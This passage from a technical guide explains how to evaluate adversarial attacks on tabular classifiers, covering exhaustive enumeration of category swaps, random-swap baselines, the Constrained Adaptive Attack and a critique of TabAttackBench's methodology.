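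The paper also doesn't report query counts. It gives an average of 3.3 to 10 iterations, with a maximum of 10, but one iteration can involve several queries. Calculating SHAP values requires either many more queries or knowledge of the model. A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares with two alternatives each, so 18 queries are enough to try every change to one square, and another 144 cover every change to two. A label-only attack on such data should at least beat this exhaustive search.

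## Telling a robust classifier from a weak attack

When an attack fails on most records, the classifier may resist every change within the budget, or the search may have missed the changes that work. A low success rate doesn't show which is true. For example, a new evaluation raised the measured attack success rate against PAD-SMA from below 17% to almost 95%. After removing invalid outputs with the validity checklist, a tester can run five tests, starting with enumeration because it is the only one that can prove a record safe.

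### Enumerate the small changes

Suppose a dataset has 12 categorical features with 8 values each, alongside some numeric columns. Each categorical feature has 7 alternatives to its current value, so a record has 12 × 7 = 84 single swaps. There are 66 pairs of these features with 7 × 7 combinations each, or 3,234 double swaps. The table shows how long an exhaustive search would take at two assumed speeds.

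| Swaps | Candidates per record | For 1,000 records | Own model, 100,000 per second | Remote service, 10 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84,000 | 0.8 seconds | 2.3 hours |
| 2 | 3,234 | 3.2 million | 32 seconds | 3.7 days |
| 3 | 75,460 | 75 million | 13 minutes | 87 days |
| 4 | 1,188,495 | 1.2 billion | 3.3 hours | 3.8 years |

A classifier's owner can test every combination of one or two swaps instead of guessing, and even three swaps are feasible. The owner can also skip the pairs for records that a single swap already breaks. If single swaps break 600 of the 1,000 records, testing pairs on the other 400 takes 1.3 million model runs instead of 3.2 million.

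Enumeration provides a ground truth for judging other attacks. If it finds a successful single swap for 400 records and an attack with a budget of one swap succeeds on only 250 of them, the attack has missed 150 vulnerable records. Its failures at larger budgets, where nobody can check them, are then weak evidence that the classifier is robust. If the attack reports a success that enumeration rules out, either its output is invalid or one of the programs has a bug.

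This enumeration covers only swaps that leave the numeric columns unchanged. The tester can add integer columns to it if their limits are narrow. Two counters that may each move by up to 2 in either direction add 8 single changes and 688 pairs. For continuous columns, the tester can run a gradient attack from the original record and from each of the 84 swapped records.

For features with a thousand values, single swaps are still feasible on a sample. Fifty intrusion reports take 1.1 million runs.

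### Compare with random swaps and with no attack

An attack should beat random swaps that use the same number of queries. Suppose 10 of the 3,234 double swaps succeed. The chance that 200 random ones include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 10/3,234)²⁰⁰ ≈ 46%

An attack that spends 200 queries on such records and succeeds less often than this does worse than chance.

A second baseline is to submit the records unaltered. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* includes this "identity attack" as a control. The baseline matters because some success rates include errors that the model makes without any attack. *TabAttackBench* counts every prediction that differs from the correct label. Its logistic regression classifies only 66.5% of the COMPAS records correctly, so by this formula submitting them unaltered has a success rate of 33.5%. *TabAttackBench* also tests random Gaussian noise,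 which had a success rate of up to 65.9%.

### Check that success doesn't fall as the budget grows

A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the true number of vulnerable records can't fall as the budget grows. If an attack's success rate falls, the search is missing adversarial examples that exist.

He and colleagues tested BIM, an attack that repeats a gradient step, on FTTransformer, a neural network for tabular data. At the largest budget, the attack's success rate dropped from about 35% to nearly zero on breast cancer data and from 100% to about 40% on particle physics data. The drop disappeared when they cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the iterations to 20. A tester who had tried only the largest budget with the default settings would have called the network robust.

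Saving every success also prevents the drop, because a valid record found at a budget of two swaps still counts at a budget of three.

### Compare success before and after rounding

AURORA, the tool by Silva and colleagues, requires every attack to return one attempt per record in the original order, so a tester can compare each record's results with and without repair.

Suppose a relaxed attack succeeds on 700 of 1,000 records, but only 200 of those successes remain after rounding. The other 500 are the best place to look for missed attacks. For each of them, the tester can take the four features that the relaxed solution changed most and try every combination of their values. With 8 values per feature, that is 8⁴ − 1 = 4,095 candidates, excluding the original. If none works, the relaxed success probably depended on mixtures of categories, although changing another feature could still succeed.

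If the relaxed attack itself fails on almost every input, the first thing to check is the gradient. It can be zero when a network looks up categories in an embedding table, as it can with decision trees. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes six measurements that automatically detect failures in the optimisation of gradient attacks, and warns that evaluations can overestimate robustness even when they follow the usual guidelines. These measurements cover only the gradient search, so they can't detect when a later rounding step undoes a successful attack.

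### Rerun with a different family of attack

Gradient attacks, searches over complete records and attacks transferred from another model fail for different reasons. Simonetto and colleagues attacked a random forest trained on loan data with a genetic search, which reduced its accuracy to 22.3%. Records altered to fool neural networks reduced the same forest's accuracy to 5.3%, so the direct search had missed many successful attacks even though it had full access to the forest's scores.

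If different families of attack give similar results, that is evidence that the classifier is robust. On the same loan data, a network called STG is 66.4% accurate without an attack. A gradient attack lowered this to 55.5%, a genetic search to 55.4% and a graph search to 53.0%. Running the genetic search for 1,000 generations instead of 100 made no difference. These attacks had a distance limit of 0.5, so the results are evidence of robustness only to small numeric changes.

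The tester should combine the attacks record by record, counting a record as robust only if every attack fails on it. AURORA's worst case uses the most effective attack for each objective, but two attacks with equal success rates may break different records. In tests by Simonetto and colleagues, the gradient attack broke 477 records that the genetic search missed, and the genetic search broke 953 that the gradient attack missed.

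### The Constrained Adaptive Attack

Running every attack on every record wastes time on records that the first one has already broken. The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which Simonetto and colleagues published in 2024, therefore runs a fast attack first and a slow one only on the survivors:

1. Set aside the records that the model already gets wrong.
2. Run the gradient attack CAPGD on the rest for ten iterations, from the original record and from a random point within the budget.
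3. Count an output as a success only if it is valid, gets the wrong label and lies within the distance limit. Remove the records with a success.
4. Run MOEVA, a genetic algorithm, on the survivors for 100 generations of 100 new records each. It favours records with a low score for the correct class, a small distance and few broken rules.
5. Apply the same check again. The remaining records count as robust.

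CAPGD handles a column with a few allowed values through a penalty in its loss. If a loan can run for only 36 or 60 months, a term of t months has the penalty

min(|t − 36|, |t − 60|)

A term of 45 months has a penalty of 9. If an attack starts at 36, the penalty pulls the term back toward 36 until it passes 48, so small steps can get stuck, much as they do with rounding. A genetic search can jump straight to 60.

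The table shows the percentage of records that the models still classified correctly, and the running time in seconds, for six of the 20 combinations of data and network.

| Data and network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Time, MOEVA | Time, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 75 | 17 |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 90 | 73 |
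| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 124 | 83 |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 49 | 13 |
| Botnets, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 107 | 116 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 77 | 25 |

The gain from the second stage varies widely between datasets. On the phishing, loan and intensive care data, it lowered accuracy by a median of 2 percentage points and at most 19. On the botnet data, the first stage, CAPGD, did not lower accuracy, and the second stage lowered it by 54 points for VIME and 96 for TabNet. The first stage mainly saves time, but where it fails completely, it adds 8 to 16% to the running time.

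Two of the botnet networks, STG and TabTransformer, still withstood CAA completely, and a third, RLN, lost less than four points. Simonetto and colleagues then varied the length of the genetic search. These are the percentages of correct classifications:

| Data and network | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnets, RLN | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| Botnets, VIME | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
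| Botnets, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 10.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 10.5 |

RLN looks almost as robust as STG when the attack runs for the default 100 generations, but a longer search breaks it completely. This also casts doubt on a result for adversarial training, which raised VIME's accuracy under attack on the botnet data from 40.8% to 94.0%. That attack used the default settings, under which RLN also kept 94.0% accuracy without any defense.

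In the last row, a longer search finds fewer attacks. MOEVA has to discard some records in every generation, and Simonetto and colleagues argue that it discarded successful ones. With a population ten times as large, success rose steadily, but the search took 3.4 times as long. Saving each successful record as soon as it appears would probably take less computation.

Raising the distance limit from 1 to 5 caused a similar problem. On the loan data, STG's accuracy under attack rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. Of the limits tested, only 5 is large enough to allow category swaps in plain one-hot encoding, so CAA did worse at the one limit where swaps were possible. The researchers warn that large budgets can produce invalid outputs if the data rules contradict each other.

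For the table with 12 categorical features, MOEVA generates 10,000 new records per survivor, about three times the number of possible single and double swaps. At a budget of two swaps, enumeration therefore takes less computation, and it shows with certainty whether an adversarial example exists.

*TabularBench* (2024) adopted CAA as its standard test. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, TabPFNv2 and TabICL kept only 8.5% and 10.2% accuracy under CAA on the loan data. High accuracy under CAA needs further diagnosis, but accuracy this low needs little, because each successful attack has passed CAA's checks.

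### TabAttackBench and attacks designed for images

For their 2025 benchmark, He and colleagues chose five image-benchmark attacks that they could extend to tables: FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. They tested these, all with full access to the model, on logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and two transformers, TabTransformer and FTTransformer. Only three of the 11 datasets have categorical features: Adult, COMPAS and electricity prices.

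FGSM, BIM and PGD had the highest success rates on most datasets, and on numeric data single-step FGSM often did as well as the other two. Carlini–Wagner was inconsistent and sometimes barely beat random noise. On Adult, the transformers withstood larger perturbations than the simpler models.

The more successful attacks were also more conspicuous. On the Adult dataset, nearly all the examples from FGSM, BIM and PGD were statistical outliers, compared with 14 to 34% for Carlini–Wagner and 20 to 46% for DeepFool. He et al. conclude that DeepFool best balances success and imperceptibility.

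Part of this comparison is doubtful. The benchmark states a limit of 0.3 per coordinate for FGSM, BIM and PGD. The breast cancer data has 30 columns, so the maximum Euclidean distance under that limit is 0.3 × √30 ≈ 1.64, yet PGD's average distance on FTTransformer is 2.11. The appendix lists the best budget for this network as 1 for PGD and 0.1 for BIM, so the distances probably come from these separate budgets. That would explain why PGD's changes were six times as large as BIM's, which the researchers attribute to PGD's method of optimisation.

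One-hot encoding distorts the count of changed features. Adult has six numeric columns here, and its eight categorical features are encoded as 99 coordinates. An attack that alters every numeric column and no category changes 43% of the features but only 6% of the coordinates. The combined imperceptibility score makes this worse because it is a harmonic mean of four measures. Lower is better for each measure, so the best one has the most influence. The values 0.05, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 have a harmonic mean of 0.16, although their ordinary average is 0.54. An attack can therefore get a good score because the table has many one-hot coordinates, even if most of the attack's examples are outliers.

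FGSM and BIM changed 40 to 52% of the one-hot coordinates for logistic regression but almost none for the neural networks. Both attacks move every coordinate with a nonzero gradient, however small, so the networks' gradient for the categories was probably zero, perhaps because they used embedding tables. He et al. instead describe the result as a preference for numeric features.

The researchers say PGD changes about half of the one-hot coordinates because of its projection step, but its random start is a more likely reason. The start shifts each coordinate up or down at random, and clipping to between 0 and 1 then undoes about half of these shifts. If so, PGD was not searching among categories either.

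Several conclusions therefore depend on the choice of image attacks. The transformers' apparent robustness on Adult may only mean that they rely more on columns that the attacks didn't search. DeepFool's lead and the bias towards numeric columns are not evidence about attacks that swap categories. The success rates on mixed data also include invalid records, because the formula doesn't check validity. The results for continuous columns and the lesson from BIM's falling success rate are less affected.

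### Choosing a method

The table gives a starting point for each situation. "Few" means few enough that the tester can try all single swaps, and ideally all pairs.

| Access | Columns | Categories per feature | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Categorical | Few | Enumeration, then greedy search with a beam |
| Gradients | Categorical | Hundreds or more | FEAT or PCAA, with enumeration on a sample |
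| Gradients | Mixed | Any number | TabPGD with CWL0, then a genetic or greedy search on the survivors |
| Gradients | Thousands of yes/no bits | Two | GRAMS or sigma-binary |
| Full access to a tree ensemble | Mixed | Any number | Exact program with the one-hot rule, or leaf search if the ensemble is too large |
| Scores | Mixed | Few | Enumeration of swaps, then Universal Greedy with a grid for numeric columns |
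| Scores | Categorical | Hundreds or more | FEAT-B or a genetic search |
| Labels | Categorical | Few | Enumeration, then uniform-cost search |
| Labels | Mixed | Any number | Start from a real record with the desired label and restore its features one by one, or use *Boundary on the Table* with a repair before every query |

If each change has a cost and the tester wants the attack with the lowest total cost, uniform-cost search is the safest choice at any level of access to the model, as long as the graph is small enough to search.

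### What a report must state

A reader can judge a robustness result only if the report gives the following details:

- The encoding of every column, including any dropped category and the treatment of unknown ones.
- The allowed changes: which features the attacker may alter, in which direction and to which values, and which combinations are impossible.
- The budget in units that apply to complete swaps, such as a number of features or a price, with separate limits for numeric columns.
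- The validity rate, meaning the share of outputs that pass the checklist, together with the success rate before and after the removal of invalid ones.
- The number of queries per record, with gradient computations listed separately. The report should also give the iteration or time limit and say whether a larger one changed the result.
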